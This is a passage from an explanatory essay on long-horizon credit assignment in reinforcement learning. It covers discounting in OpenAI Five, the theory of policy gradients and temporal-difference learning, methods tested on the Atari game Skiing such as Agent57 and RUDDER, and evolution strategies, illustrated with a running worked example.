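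The experiment shows that consequences several minutes away were improving the policy, which many researchers had not expected. OpenAI itself had believed that long horizons would need fundamentally new methods. The experiment doesn't show that a 14-minute horizon was better than a six-minute one. A second agent, which the team later trained from scratch with a horizon that never exceeded six minutes, beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. That agent had other advantages, such as training on the final version of the game from the beginning, but the last increase in the horizon, from six minutes to 14, clearly wasn't essential.

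In another experiment, the team removed all the intermediate rewards and scored only winning and losing, with a horizon of one hour. The agent learned far more slowly, but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. It played the beginning of the game worse than the end. Noise is a more likely explanation than discounting alone, since the result of a game depends on thousands of decisions made after the opening. Discounting alone probably doesn't explain the difference because, with this γ, a win 45 minutes after the opening is still weighted at 47% of its full value there.

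The agent's play offers some evidence about its planning horizon. The 2018 version repeatedly gave up the part of the map where its own heroes could most safely collect gold, in exchange for control of the enemy's equivalent area. It also gave up gold to gather its heroes and attack towers. OpenAI took this as a sign that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon". A professional commentator said he had learned the first tactic only after eight years of play. Unlike a language model that prepares a rhyme, OpenAI Five can't have learned these tactics by imitating people who planned, because it trained on no human games.

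The final agent used its slow-recharging abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. This might be short-sighted, or the agent might have estimated the value of these abilities more accurately than people do.

A sacrifice that brings a later benefit can also be a fixed reaction, as with the seed-hiding bird. Berner and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of planning in the LSTM's memory. They trained small additional networks to use the memory to predict whether a hero would soon help to destroy a given building, and prevented this training from changing the memory. In one game against the world champions, the predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower and fell when opponents chased them away. So the memory held information about what the heroes were likely to do next. The team didn't alter that information to see whether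 the behaviour changed, so it remains unclear whether the agent used it as a plan.

Training could still get stuck despite the long horizon. At one point all five heroes stayed together on one of the map's three main paths, which brought more reward at first but less in the long run, because they lost the resources on the other two. The team then assigned heroes to paths at random and penalised them for leaving, although a later comparison suggested that this had hardly helped. The agents also learned early to avoid a powerful monster called Roshan, and might never have discovered that they had become strong enough to defeat it, so the team randomly weakened it in some training games.

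In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, and OpenAI switched it off the same month. According to OpenAI, the agent had by then played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. Policy gradients have since become a standard way to train language models, often with a single score at the end and no discount.

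### A preference or a way to reduce noise?

People justify discounting in two ways. Some treat γ as part of the goal. It sets how much the agent should care about later rewards, much as an interest rate does for money, and so shortens the horizon over which the agent is scored. An agent that refuses the trade of 1 for 3 at γ = 0.98 is then doing what its designer asked. Others care about the full sum of rewards and discount only because distant rewards are too noisy to learn from. Discounting then limits how far back credit reaches, and the refusal is a mistake that the designer accepts in return for faster learning.

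OpenAI's practice fits the second view better. The team wanted to win games, and a win after 45 minutes is worth as much as a win after 20. The team also kept raising γ as the agent improved, which would be odd if γ described the goal.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give this view a mathematical basis. They separate the discount factor that defines success from the one the agent plans with. Their agent estimates from limited data how its actions affect the world, then calculates the best policy for that estimate. A shorter planning horizon can improve the policy when the estimate is imperfect, but with a perfect estimate it can only save computation or make the policy worse.

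The reason is overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the data instead of real patterns. With γ at 0 and known rewards, the best policy is to take the largest immediate reward in each situation, whatever the agent believes about the future. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on how the world works, so errors in the agent's estimate of the world are more likely to make a bad policy look best. Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the planning discount γ approaches the true discount, while the second grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

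They then tested this on 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions, and evaluated every policy with a discount of 0.99. The best planning discount could be well below 0.99, and it tended to rise as the agent had more data. These agents planned with an explicit model, which OpenAI Five did not have, so the theorem doesn't cover its training. But the trade-off is similar to the one in the coin-toss table, and it gives a reason to lengthen the horizon as data accumulate.

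### What the usual update maximises

Neither view exactly describes what most programs calculate. If γ defined the goal from the start of the episode, a decision at step *t* would need an extra weight of γᵗ, because all its consequences come at least *t* steps after the start. With a half-life of five minutes, a decision made half an hour into a game of Dota would count about one sixtieth as much as one made at the start. Most programs leave this weight out. *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction* (2019) suggests they do so to avoid wasting data from late in the episode, and *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) cites stability and lower variance.

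Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, asked what such programs maximise instead, and proved that there may be no such quantity. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it makes the right choice twice in a row. The usual update multiplies the reward by γ when it adjusts the first choice, but uses the full reward when it adjusts the second. Suppose these two adjustments were the eastward and northward slopes of a smooth landscape whose height is the quantity being maximised. The eastward slope would then change as one walked north at the same rate as the northward slope changed as one walked east. In the example the two rates differ by a factor of γ, so the updates can't be the slopes of any such landscape.

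They also constructed a case in which the usual update leads to the worst possible policy. In this case, an agent with γ = 0 has to follow the same habit, A or B, in every situation.

| Habit | First reward | Second reward | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +1 | −2 | +100 | +99 |
| Always B | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

A is better whether the goal is to maximize the first reward or the total. But the update adds up the immediate advantage of each choice. A leads by 2 in the first situation and B leads by 4 in the second, so training makes B more and more likely. Nota and Thomas say that similar cases exist with γ at 0.99 or higher if the episodes are long enough.

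The update can also be seen as an approximation to the undiscounted gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) starts from the fact that the undiscounted return equals a weighted sum of discounted returns, with a weight of 1 for the first situation and 1 − γ for each later one. In the running example with γ = 0.98, the discounted return at the moment of payment is −0.60, and the weighted returns of the later situations add up to 2.60. Together they make 2, the true value of paying. The usual update leaves out how an action affects which situations the agent reaches later, so it adjusts the decision to pay using only the −0.60. The paper shows that the resulting bias is at most proportional to 1 − γ, so it disappears as γ approaches 1.

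This supports the noise-reduction view of what the method approximates. But the finished agent behaves as if it had a preference. With γ fixed at 0.98, it refuses the trade no matter how long it trains, and the refusal doesn't show which view its designer held.

It is less clear how much the theoretical problem matters in practice. Nota and Thomas reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO. All eight omit the additional weight, and only one of the original papers acknowledged this. However, in an October 2026 revision of their paper, Nota and Thomas stress that the proof covers the basic update and not every complete algorithm. PPO, for example, does follow the gradient of a temporary objective for each batch of data. They also accept that such methods work well, and consider the reason an open question.

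### Demski and Shah on whether REINFORCE needs a model

The same ambiguity about discounting came up in the comments on Demski's essay about credit assignment. Demski had argued that a learner that acts must first learn to predict. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered REINFORCE as a counterexample, since it adjusts actions directly from rewards. He thought learned predictions made REINFORCE more efficient but weren't necessary.

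Demski first replied that REINFORCE avoids the problem only by dividing experience into episodes and matching each action with all the later rewards in its episode. If the episode never ended, the algorithm would never make an update. He regarded the episode boundary as a form of myopia, which would fit his conjecture about gradients and myopia. Shah then proposed a version without episodes that updates all the actions so far whenever a reward arrives, with less weight on older ones. He expected it to work to some extent, though he stressed that he wasn't confident.

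Demski's next objection was that the fading weights are a fixed and rather poor model of the world, in which actions mostly affect the rewards that come soon after them. He later withdrew this objection because an action that gets undeserved blame will get undeserved credit at other times, so the mistakes should average out, as they do in the calculation for irrelevant actions above. He concluded that the fading weights are better understood as specifying how much the system values distant rewards. On that reading, discounted REINFORCE needs no model, and he called it a plausible counterexample to his claim. He remained unsure whether it requires the environment to have certain properties, for instance that an agent's past doesn't permanently cut it off from situations it could learn from.

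Shah's example weakens the claim that prediction has to come first, but it weakens the conjecture about myopia much less. Demski accepted the example by treating the discount as a preference, and an agent that learns such a preference cares less about the distant future. Setting γ to 1 removes the preference, but then the original algorithm can't learn anything until the episode ends.

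## Learned value estimates: Atari games with delayed penalties

A learner that can predict the rest of the return can judge an action before the episode ends by comparing its predictions from before and after the action.

### Value functions and the Bellman equation

A value function estimates the expected return from a given situation, or state. The state value v(*s*) is the expected return if the agent starts in state *s* and follows its current policy. The action value q(*s*, *a*), also called the Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the policy. Biologists calculate a similar quantity, called reproductive value, for organisms.

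Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. An agent with accurate action values can therefore make far-sighted choices without looking ahead, by picking the action with the highest value.

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, splits the return into the next reward *r* and everything after it:

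v(s) = average of [r + γ·v(s′)]

Here *s′* is the next state, and the average is over everything that might happen in one step. A learner can start with arbitrary values and repeatedly replace each one with the right-hand side. If γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values approach the true ones.

Calculating that average requires knowing how the world works. Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses a single observed step instead:

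V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

V is the learner's current estimate and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the TD error, which is positive when a step turns out better than expected. Neuroscientists have linked dopamine to a similar signal. The update moves one estimate towards a later one, which is called bootstrapping.

### A hundred episodes before the news arrives

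In the running example, suppose the agent decides in state 0 whether to give up 1 unit. If it does, it passes through states 1 to 100 and receives 3 units as it leaves state 100. All estimates start at zero, there is no discount, and α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with its target. The agent updates each state's estimate as it leaves that state. The table shows the estimates if the agent gives up the unit in every episode.

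| After episode | Paying in state 0 | State 1 | State 2 | States 3 to 98 | State 99 | State 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | all 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | all 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 in state 98 only | 3 | 3 |
| 99 | −1 | 0 | 3 | all 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | −1 | 3 | 3 | all 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 101 | +2 | 3 | 3 | all 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the first episode, the agent updates state 99 before it has learned that state 100 has any value. That information therefore reaches state 99 in the second episode, state 98 in the third, and so on. If a program made the same updates from the last state to the first, the information would reach all the earlier states in one episode.

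For a hundred episodes, the agent learns only that paying costs 1 unit. If it always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would stop paying after the first episode, and information about the later outcome would stop spreading back to the estimate for paying. Value-learning agents therefore choose some actions at random. An agent that pays in one episode out of ten would need about a thousand episodes to learn that paying is worthwhile.

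If the environment has any randomness, α has to be well below 1 so that the learner averages over many episodes. Information about the outcome then takes even longer to reach earlier states. With α at 0.1, the first update to reach state 1 is 3 × 0.1¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The estimate for paying turns positive only after about 970 episodes in which the agent pays.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the first update shrinks exponentially with the delay in this way, and conclude that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. That conclusion is too strong for the simple chain above, where later updates are much larger than the first and the number of episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to the delay. They are considering a harder case, in which an agent moves through random sequences of states and may rarely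 see the same sequence twice.

### Multi-step returns and lambda

A learner can speed up the news by waiting a few steps before it bootstraps. The *n*-step return adds up *n* observed rewards and uses an estimate only for the rest:

rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·V(sₜ₊ₙ)

With *n* at 10, information about the outcome moves back ten states per episode, but the target now includes the randomness of ten steps. Suppose each of the hundred steps after the payment again gives a reward of +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss.

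| Steps before bootstrapping | Episode in which the 3 units first affect the estimate for paying | Standard deviation of the target for state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 5 |
| The whole episode | 1 | 10 |

The choice of target trades bias against variance. A one-step target has little noise, but it is wrong as long as the next state's estimate is wrong. The full return (the Monte Carlo target) is right on average from the first episode, but it varies with every random event along the way.

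Many algorithms blend all the *n*-step returns instead of choosing a single *n*, giving each return λ times the weight of the one before. At λ = 0 the blend is the one-step target, and at λ = 1 it is the full return. An equivalent method gives every visited state an "eligibility trace", a number that decays by a factor of γλ per step. When a TD error occurs, each state's estimate changes in proportion to its trace.

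With λ at 0.9 and no discount, the trace of the payment has faded to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, when the 3 units arrive. The vanishing gradient in a recurrent network with a weight of 0.9 shrank by the same factor. With λ at 0.99, the remaining trace is 0.37, but the target contains much more of the noise.

### The critic in an actor-critic method

Actor-critic methods combine a policy (the actor) with a value function (the critic). The actor learns by a policy gradient, as in REINFORCE, but uses an estimate of the action's advantage in place of the return. The advantage is how much better the action was than the policy's average. The simplest estimate is the TD error, r + γ·V(s′) − V(s).

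Suppose the actor pays half the time, and the critic has already learned that state 0 is worth 1 and state 1 is worth 3. Paying then has an advantage of −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, and not paying has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. An update from either action makes the actor more likely to pay, and the later coin tosses don't affect it.

A critic that hasn't yet learned to predict the 3 units values state 1 at 0 and state 0 at −0.5. Paying then has an advantage of −0.5, so the actor learns not to pay, and the critic gets no more episodes that could correct its estimate. Value estimates can help assign credit over long delays, but a wrong estimate can make an agent shortsighted even when its score counts every reward. The learned estimates in OpenAI Five came from a critic of this kind.

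### Skiing

*Skiing*, a game for the Atari 2600 console, is a standard test of learning from delayed penalties. The player must ski downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the player's time, but the agent receives its reward, a penalty proportional to the total time, only at the end of the run (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020, *Agent57*).

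With a discount of 0.99, a penalty a thousand decisions away has 0.004% of its full weight. With 0.9999 it has 90%, but the returns are much noisier. Discounting also gives the agent a reason to put off finishing, because a later penalty counts for less.

By 2020 the best agents beat a standard human score on most of the 57 Atari games that researchers commonly use, but they often learned nothing on the rest. MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, beat the human score on 51 games but scored far below random play on Skiing, possibly because it tended to delay finishing the course. R2D2, a value-learning agent with a recurrent memory, beat the human score on 52.

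Agent57, built by the AI company DeepMind, was the first to exceed the benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It trains 32 policies that share one network design but differ in their discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and in how strongly they seek out new situations. The policies that explore most have the shortest horizons. At the start of each episode, a separate program called a bandit chooses which policy plays, based mostly on how well each one has done recently.

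The bandit chooses among policies by their undiscounted scores over the whole episode, even though every value function in the family discounts the future. A discount factor that makes the agent ignore missed gates leads to low scores, so the bandit chooses it less often. On Skiing, the bandit settled on a high discount factor soon after the agent began to learn.

| Player | Score on Skiing (closer to zero is better) |
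|---|---|
| Best possible | −3,272 |
| R2D2 with a bandit choosing the discount | −3,851 |
| Agent57 | −4,203 |
| Human benchmark | −4,337 |
| R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999 | −4,596 |
| R2D2 with a longer backpropagation window | −10,784 |
| Random play | −17,098 |
| MuZero | −29,968 |

The version of R2D2 with a bandit had no reward for exploring, so its score suggests that the choice of discount mattered most on this game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999 also beat the human benchmark, but its score in their table is slightly below that benchmark. That setting made R2D2 very unstable across the full set of games, whereas the bandit could choose a different discount for each game.

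Agent57's margin over the human benchmark is small compared with the variation between its training runs, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 600 points. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, the last of the 57. At 60 frames per second, that is about 41 years of play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say Skiing took so long because the high discount factor makes the returns so variable that the agent needs more data.

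Doubling the length of the sequences through which the network backpropagates, from 80 steps to 160, helped most in *Solaris*, another game with long delays. Agent57 scored 44,200 there with 160-step sequences and 17,254 with 80-step ones.

### Moving the reward to the decision that earned it

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed removing the delay. Their method, RUDDER, trains an LSTM to read an episode and predict its final return at every step. Each step receives a new reward equal to the change in the prediction.

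If the agent in the running example pays half the time, a well-trained LSTM predicts a return of 1 before the decision. Paying raises the prediction to 2 and not paying lowers it to 0, so the agent immediately receives a reward of +1 or −1. When the 3 units arrive a hundred steps later, the prediction doesn't change, so the new reward is zero.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing rewards within an episode doesn't change which policies are best, as long as each episode's total stays the same. If the predictions are perfect, the learner can compare actions by averaging the reward that immediately follows each one, without estimating future rewards.

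RUDDER was tested on several artificial problems, one of which closely resembles the running example. In that problem, the right first two moves lose 50 points immediately but earn 150 at step 20, while any other opening earns 50 immediately. RUDDER learned to accept the early loss much faster than methods using eligibility traces. In the two problems that varied the delay, its lead grew as the delay increased.

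Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games for 200 million frames each. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and plain PPO on 23. The gains were largest on games with delayed rewards.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 | 161 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | 1,188 |
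| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | 42,055 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 | −4,337 |

Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected the first four games to show the effect of delayed rewards. They didn't select Skiing, where RUDDER made no difference. Bowling can also be learned quickly without redistribution. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME, a later value-learning agent, scored 262 on Bowling after 200 million frames, compared with 240 for Agent57 after 90 billion.

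RUDDER replaces one long-range learning problem with another, because the LSTM now has to discover which early events predict the final return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences. For the Atari games, they trained it on pieces of 512 steps and cut off its gradients every 128 steps. They used an ordinary value estimate for rewards beyond the end of a piece, so the method still relied on bootstrapping for the longest delays.

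Later methods simplify the redistribution. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step in an episode an equal share of the return. This removes the delay but doesn't identify which step mattered, so the learner has to find that out by averaging over many episodes, much as REINFORCE does.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021) made considerable progress on Skiing with a different method, described in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*. Their program stores every state the agent has visited in the current episode. When a reward arrives, a network is trained to predict it as a sum of contributions from the current state and the earlier ones. The agent then gets an immediate bonus, called a synthetic return, whenever it reaches a state that regularly contributes to later rewards. This way,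 credit can reach an earlier state directly, without passing through the steps in between.

They demonstrated this with a task in which an agent can pick up a key, spends the next 60 steps collecting apples for 1 point each, and then, if it has the key, earns 5 points for opening a door. IMPALA, an ordinary actor-critic agent, learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key reliably. With synthetic returns it learned to do both, and its bonus peaked at the moment it took the key.

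IMPALA failed to learn Skiing without synthetic returns. With them, it reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, while Agent57's best run had needed 43.5 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because Raposo and colleagues report their best runs and say that results varied substantially between runs and settings. The method also assumes that only a few later states depend on earlier ones. If several states predict the same reward, nothing determines which of them gets the credit.

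### Why errors compound

When a table stores a separate value for each state, the bias from bootstrapping disappears once information about later rewards has spread back through enough earlier states. But a neural network's estimates always contain some error, and each update copies the error in the next state's estimate into the current one.

Suppose every estimate in the running example settles 0.02 below its target. State 100 is then worth 2.98 instead of 3, state 99 is worth 2.96, and state 1 is worth 1.00. The estimate for paying is −1 + 1.00 − 0.02 = −0.02, so the agent refuses a trade worth 2. Yet every TD error is only 0.02, so a programmer monitoring those errors would think training had gone well.

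Q-learning, the most common way to learn action values, builds its targets from the highest estimate in the next state, which tends to be too high. Its errors are therefore often in the same direction, so they cancel out less than random errors would. Discounting limits the total error to 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one step. This is another reason to discount, and it may help to explain why R2D2 became unstable at γ = 0.9999.

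Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data and larger networks overcome this problem. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Their four simulated robotics tasks included moving eight cubes into place and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. For each task they generated up to a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount. They also simplified the tasks, for instance by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images, so that failures would be more likely to come from the long horizon.

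None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all four failed completely on the one with eight cubes. Even with more data, performance often stopped improving well below 100%. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, helped on some tasks but weren't enough. The same methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects, so the recorded behaviour was probably good enough to learn from.

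To look for the cause, Park and colleagues built a simple "combination lock", a row of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end. The researchers compared one-step Q-learning with a version that bootstraps only every 64 steps.

The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew longer. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with the distance from the end, as in the calculation above. With 64-step returns, the running example needs only two estimates in a row instead of 101, so the same error of 0.02 would leave the value of paying at 1.96. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to help the one-step version.

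Switching from one-step to multi-step returns substantially improved performance on many of the robotics tasks, with the same network size and otherwise the same training objective. Some tasks also needed a hierarchical policy, in which one part chooses an intermediate goal and another chooses the actions to reach it. Park and colleagues argue that long horizons make the policy itself hard to learn, even from perfect values, because the right action can depend on a distant goal in complicated ways. Their method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both the value estimates and the policy. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks.

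Park and colleagues caution that no method mastered all four tasks and that a two-level hierarchy reduces the build-up of errors without removing it. In offline learning, multi-step returns also rely on the recorded behaviour being close to optimal over short stretches. If the recorded agent wasted 30 of its next 64 steps, the learner counts that waste as part of the value of the agent's first action. Park and colleagues couldn't rule out that one-step learning would succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, and they point to theoretical work suggesting that the problem isn't fundamental.

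## Evolution strategies: choosing networks by whole-episode score

Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms change a network's parameters at random, run each changed network for a whole episode, and use only its total score. They don't estimate values, so they can't accumulate errors in value estimates. Like the rule-set evolution used by Holland's rivals, they evaluate a complete policy and give no credit to individual actions.

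### Moving towards the better variants

An evolution strategy keeps a single set of parameters, θ. In each round it draws *n* random vectors ε₁ to εₙ, each with one normally distributed number per parameter, and creates *n* variants of the network, θ + σεᵢ. The number σ sets the size of the changes. Each variant plays an episode and receives a total score Fᵢ. The program then updates θ:

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢ·εᵢ

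Here α is the learning rate. The update weights each random vector by its variant's score, so on average the parameters move in a direction that raises the score. The formula resembles REINFORCE, but the randomness is in the parameters instead of the actions.

Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ, and pays the 1 unit whenever θ is above zero. Its score jumps from 0 to 2 at that point, so the score has no useful derivative. Suppose also that θ is 0, σ is 1, and the method tests the variants +0.7 and −0.7. The variant at +0.7 pays and scores 2, the other scores 0, and the update raises θ by 0.7 × α. Averaged over all possible random draws, the increase is 0.80 × α. In effect, the method replaces the score at each point with the average score of the variants around it, which turns the jump into a slope it can climb.

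The method dates from the 1960s. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) revived interest in it by showing that it could train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The researchers tested every random vector together with its opposite, as in the example above, to reduce noise. They also replaced the scores with ranks so that one lucky variant couldn't dominate an update.

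### Keeping the best networks

A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of networks and copies the best ones. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, deliberately used a very simple version. For Atari games it worked as follows:

1. Create 1,000 networks with random parameters.
2. Play one full game with each network and record its score.
3. Keep the 20 networks with the highest scores as parents.
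4. Create 1,000 offspring. Each is a copy of a randomly chosen parent, with a little random noise added to every parameter.
5. Add an unchanged copy of the best network and return to step 2.

The algorithm does not calculate a gradient, even approximately. The networks had more than four million parameters, and Such and colleagues note that many researchers had expected a method this simple to fail on networks that large.

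In the running example, suppose that half of 1,000 networks give up the 1 unit, and that a hundred coin tosses produce a standard deviation of 10 in every total score. About 62% of the 20 highest-scoring networks will be ones that give up the unit. If their offspring inherit the habit, about 99% of the population will have it after ten generations. But if only one network in the 1,000 gives up the unit, it has about a 3% chance of being among the top 20, compared with 2% for any other network. A useful new habit will therefore usually disappear by chance. Such and colleagues tested the top ten networks in each generation on 30 more episodes to limit the role of luck in choosing the single best one.

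### Delay is free, but noise and parameters are not

Neither method takes into account when a reward arrives. A network that gives up 1 unit of reward to gain 3 later finishes 2 units ahead whether the delay is 10 steps or 10,000, as long as the 3 units arrive before the episode ends. Discounted returns and one-step temporal-difference learning handle this trade worse as the delay grows.

However, the total score also includes everything else that happened in the episode. With a hundred coin tosses, the learner again needs about 200 episodes of each kind to detect the difference of 2. Giving the reward earlier, at step 10, doesn't help if the episode still runs for a hundred steps, because the total still includes all hundred tosses. An actor-critic method with an accurate critic would avoid this noise.

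Having many parameters also makes an evolution strategy less efficient. Each variant changes all of them at once, so the effect of any one parameter is mixed with the effects of the others. If the score depends equally on *d* parameters, it takes about *d* pairs of variants for the estimated slope for one parameter to be as large as its standard error, even in a game with no randomness. Where backpropagation is possible, it calculates all *d* slopes in one run.

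Salimans and colleagues reply that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters. If a programmer gives a linear model two copies of every input, the number of parameters doubles but the problem gets no harder. An evolution strategy then behaves exactly as before if the programmer also halves σ and the learning rate. In practice, Salimans and colleagues got slightly better results with larger networks.

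### How the noise grows with the length of an episode

Salimans and colleagues also compared the noise in their method with the noise in REINFORCE. In both, the update multiplies the return *R* by a random term, so its variance is roughly a product:

REINFORCE: Var[R] × Var[Σₜ d log π(aₜ|sₜ)/dθ]

Evolution strategy: Var[R] × Var[ε/σ]

A network uses the same parameters at every step, so the sum for REINFORCE has one term for each of the *T* actions in the episode. If these terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to *T*. An evolution strategy draws its random vector once per episode, so Var[ε/σ] does not depend on the episode's length.

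The argument depends on the return having little correlation with any single action, which Salimans and colleagues consider true of any hard problem. It also requires that both methods explore about equally, so that Var[R] is similar, and that REINFORCE uses the full return with a good baseline. Discounting and learned value estimates weaken the argument by reducing the effective number of steps. But they can bias the updates, so Salimans and colleagues recommend evolution strategies when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value estimates are available.

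Only the second factor is independent of episode length. In the running example, each extra coin toss adds 1 to Var[R], so going from a hundred steps to a thousand multiplies the variance of the evolution strategy's update by ten and that of REINFORCE by a hundred. Crediting each action only with later rewards roughly halves REINFORCE's variance but doesn't change how it grows with episode length.

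To test the claim, Salimans and colleagues trained agents to play the Atari game Pong, choosing an action every one, two, three or four frames. The number of decisions per game varied about fourfold, but the agents learned about equally fast, in around 100 updates. The result supports the argument for one easy game. The test also kept Var[R] roughly constant, because dividing the same game into finer steps doesn't add random events.

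The argument still appears in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, which gives the same growth in proportion to the number of actions. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) compared methods on tasks that take a language-model agent at least 5, 10 or 15 turns, and an evolution strategy performed best only on those that take at least 15.

### Results on Atari games and simulated robots

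Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train agents on 51 Atari games, with a billion frames per game, and compared them with A3C, an actor-critic method. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used about three times as many frames as A3C but a similar amount of computation, because it needs no backpropagation and no value function.

Evolution strategies' scores are mixed on the four delayed-reward games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues later chose to demonstrate RUDDER, and on *Skiing*, where the penalty for missed gates comes at the end of the run. This suggests that indifference to delay is not a decisive advantage, since such an advantage should show on games with delayed rewards.

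| Game | A3C, one day of training | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 36 | 30 |
| Seaquest | 2,300 | 1,390 |
| Skiing | −13,700 | −15,443 |
| Solaris | 1,885 | 2,090 |
| Venture | 19 | 760 |

To match the final performance of TRPO, a policy-gradient method, the evolution strategy needed 0.3 times as much experience as TRPO on a simulated swimming robot, but almost 8 times as much on a simulated two-legged walker.

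The method's clearest advantage was speed. Computers sharing the work exchange only scores, since each can recreate the others' random vectors from a shared list. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Some of these humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO.

### What random search found on Skiing

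The genetic algorithm did much better on Skiing. Such and colleagues compared it with random search, which generates many random networks and keeps the best, and with other methods, including DQN, an early value-learning method that uses a deep network.

| Method | Score on Skiing (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | −15,443 |
| DQN | −13,062 |
| A3C, four days of training | −10,911 |
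| Random search | −7,679 |
| Genetic algorithm, 1 billion frames | −6,502 |
| Genetic algorithm, 6 billion frames | −5,541 |

Such and colleagues knew of no higher score at the time, but this score was still below the human benchmark of −4,337, which Agent57 passed in 2020.

Scoring whole episodes can't explain this success by itself, because the evolution strategy also used whole-episode scores and did little better than random play (−17,098). The genetic algorithm overtook DQN's final score in its first generation, before it had selected any networks. Many random networks must therefore play Skiing fairly well, and testing a thousand was enough to find one. Selection then improved the score further.

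Such and colleagues suggest that changing parameters instead of actions may have another advantage. A changed network behaves consistently throughout an episode, for instance by tending to move upwards, so a single episode tests that tendency. An agent that randomises each action separately rarely follows one tendency long enough to test it.

Random search also found a policy for *Frostbite* that looks like planning. The player has to jump back and forth across moving ice floes to build an igloo, and gets a large reward only for entering the finished igloo. One random network, with no training to link the jumps to the reward, made a series of 17 jumps, completed the igloo and went straight in. It had a median score of 3,170 over 200 games with varied starts, while DQN averaged 797, so it wasn't replaying a memorised sequence. But the network receives only the current frame and three others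 from the previous fifth of a second, so it can react to a finished igloo on the screen but can't carry a plan from one jump to the next.

Both population methods remain greedy. Such and colleagues tested them in a maze where a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal in a straight line, but heading straight for the goal led into a dead end. The genetic algorithm got stuck there. In eight of ten runs, the evolution strategy got stuck even earlier, at a narrow corridor. Such and colleagues think this was because the evolution strategy improves the average score of its variants, and too many of them crashed into the corridor walls. When they instead rewarded networks for ending up in new places, regardless of their distance from the goal, the genetic algorithm solved the maze.

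On other problems, following a gradient was much more efficient. The genetic algorithm needed about 1,500 generations to train the humanoid to walk, compared with about 100 for the evolution strategy.

### Cutting the episode short

A reward counts the same however late it arrives, provided the score covers the whole episode. Both 2017 teams limited episode length, so rewards after the limit didn't count. Such and colleagues stopped Atari games after 20,000 frames, while Salimans and colleagues used a limit that changed during training, for example twice the average episode length.

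Long episodes also make updates rare, so programmers sometimes update the parameters after each short window of an episode. In this truncated version, all variants start a window from the same state, play to its end and receive a score for that window alone. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) showed in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* that this biases training towards short-term results, and proposed a fix.

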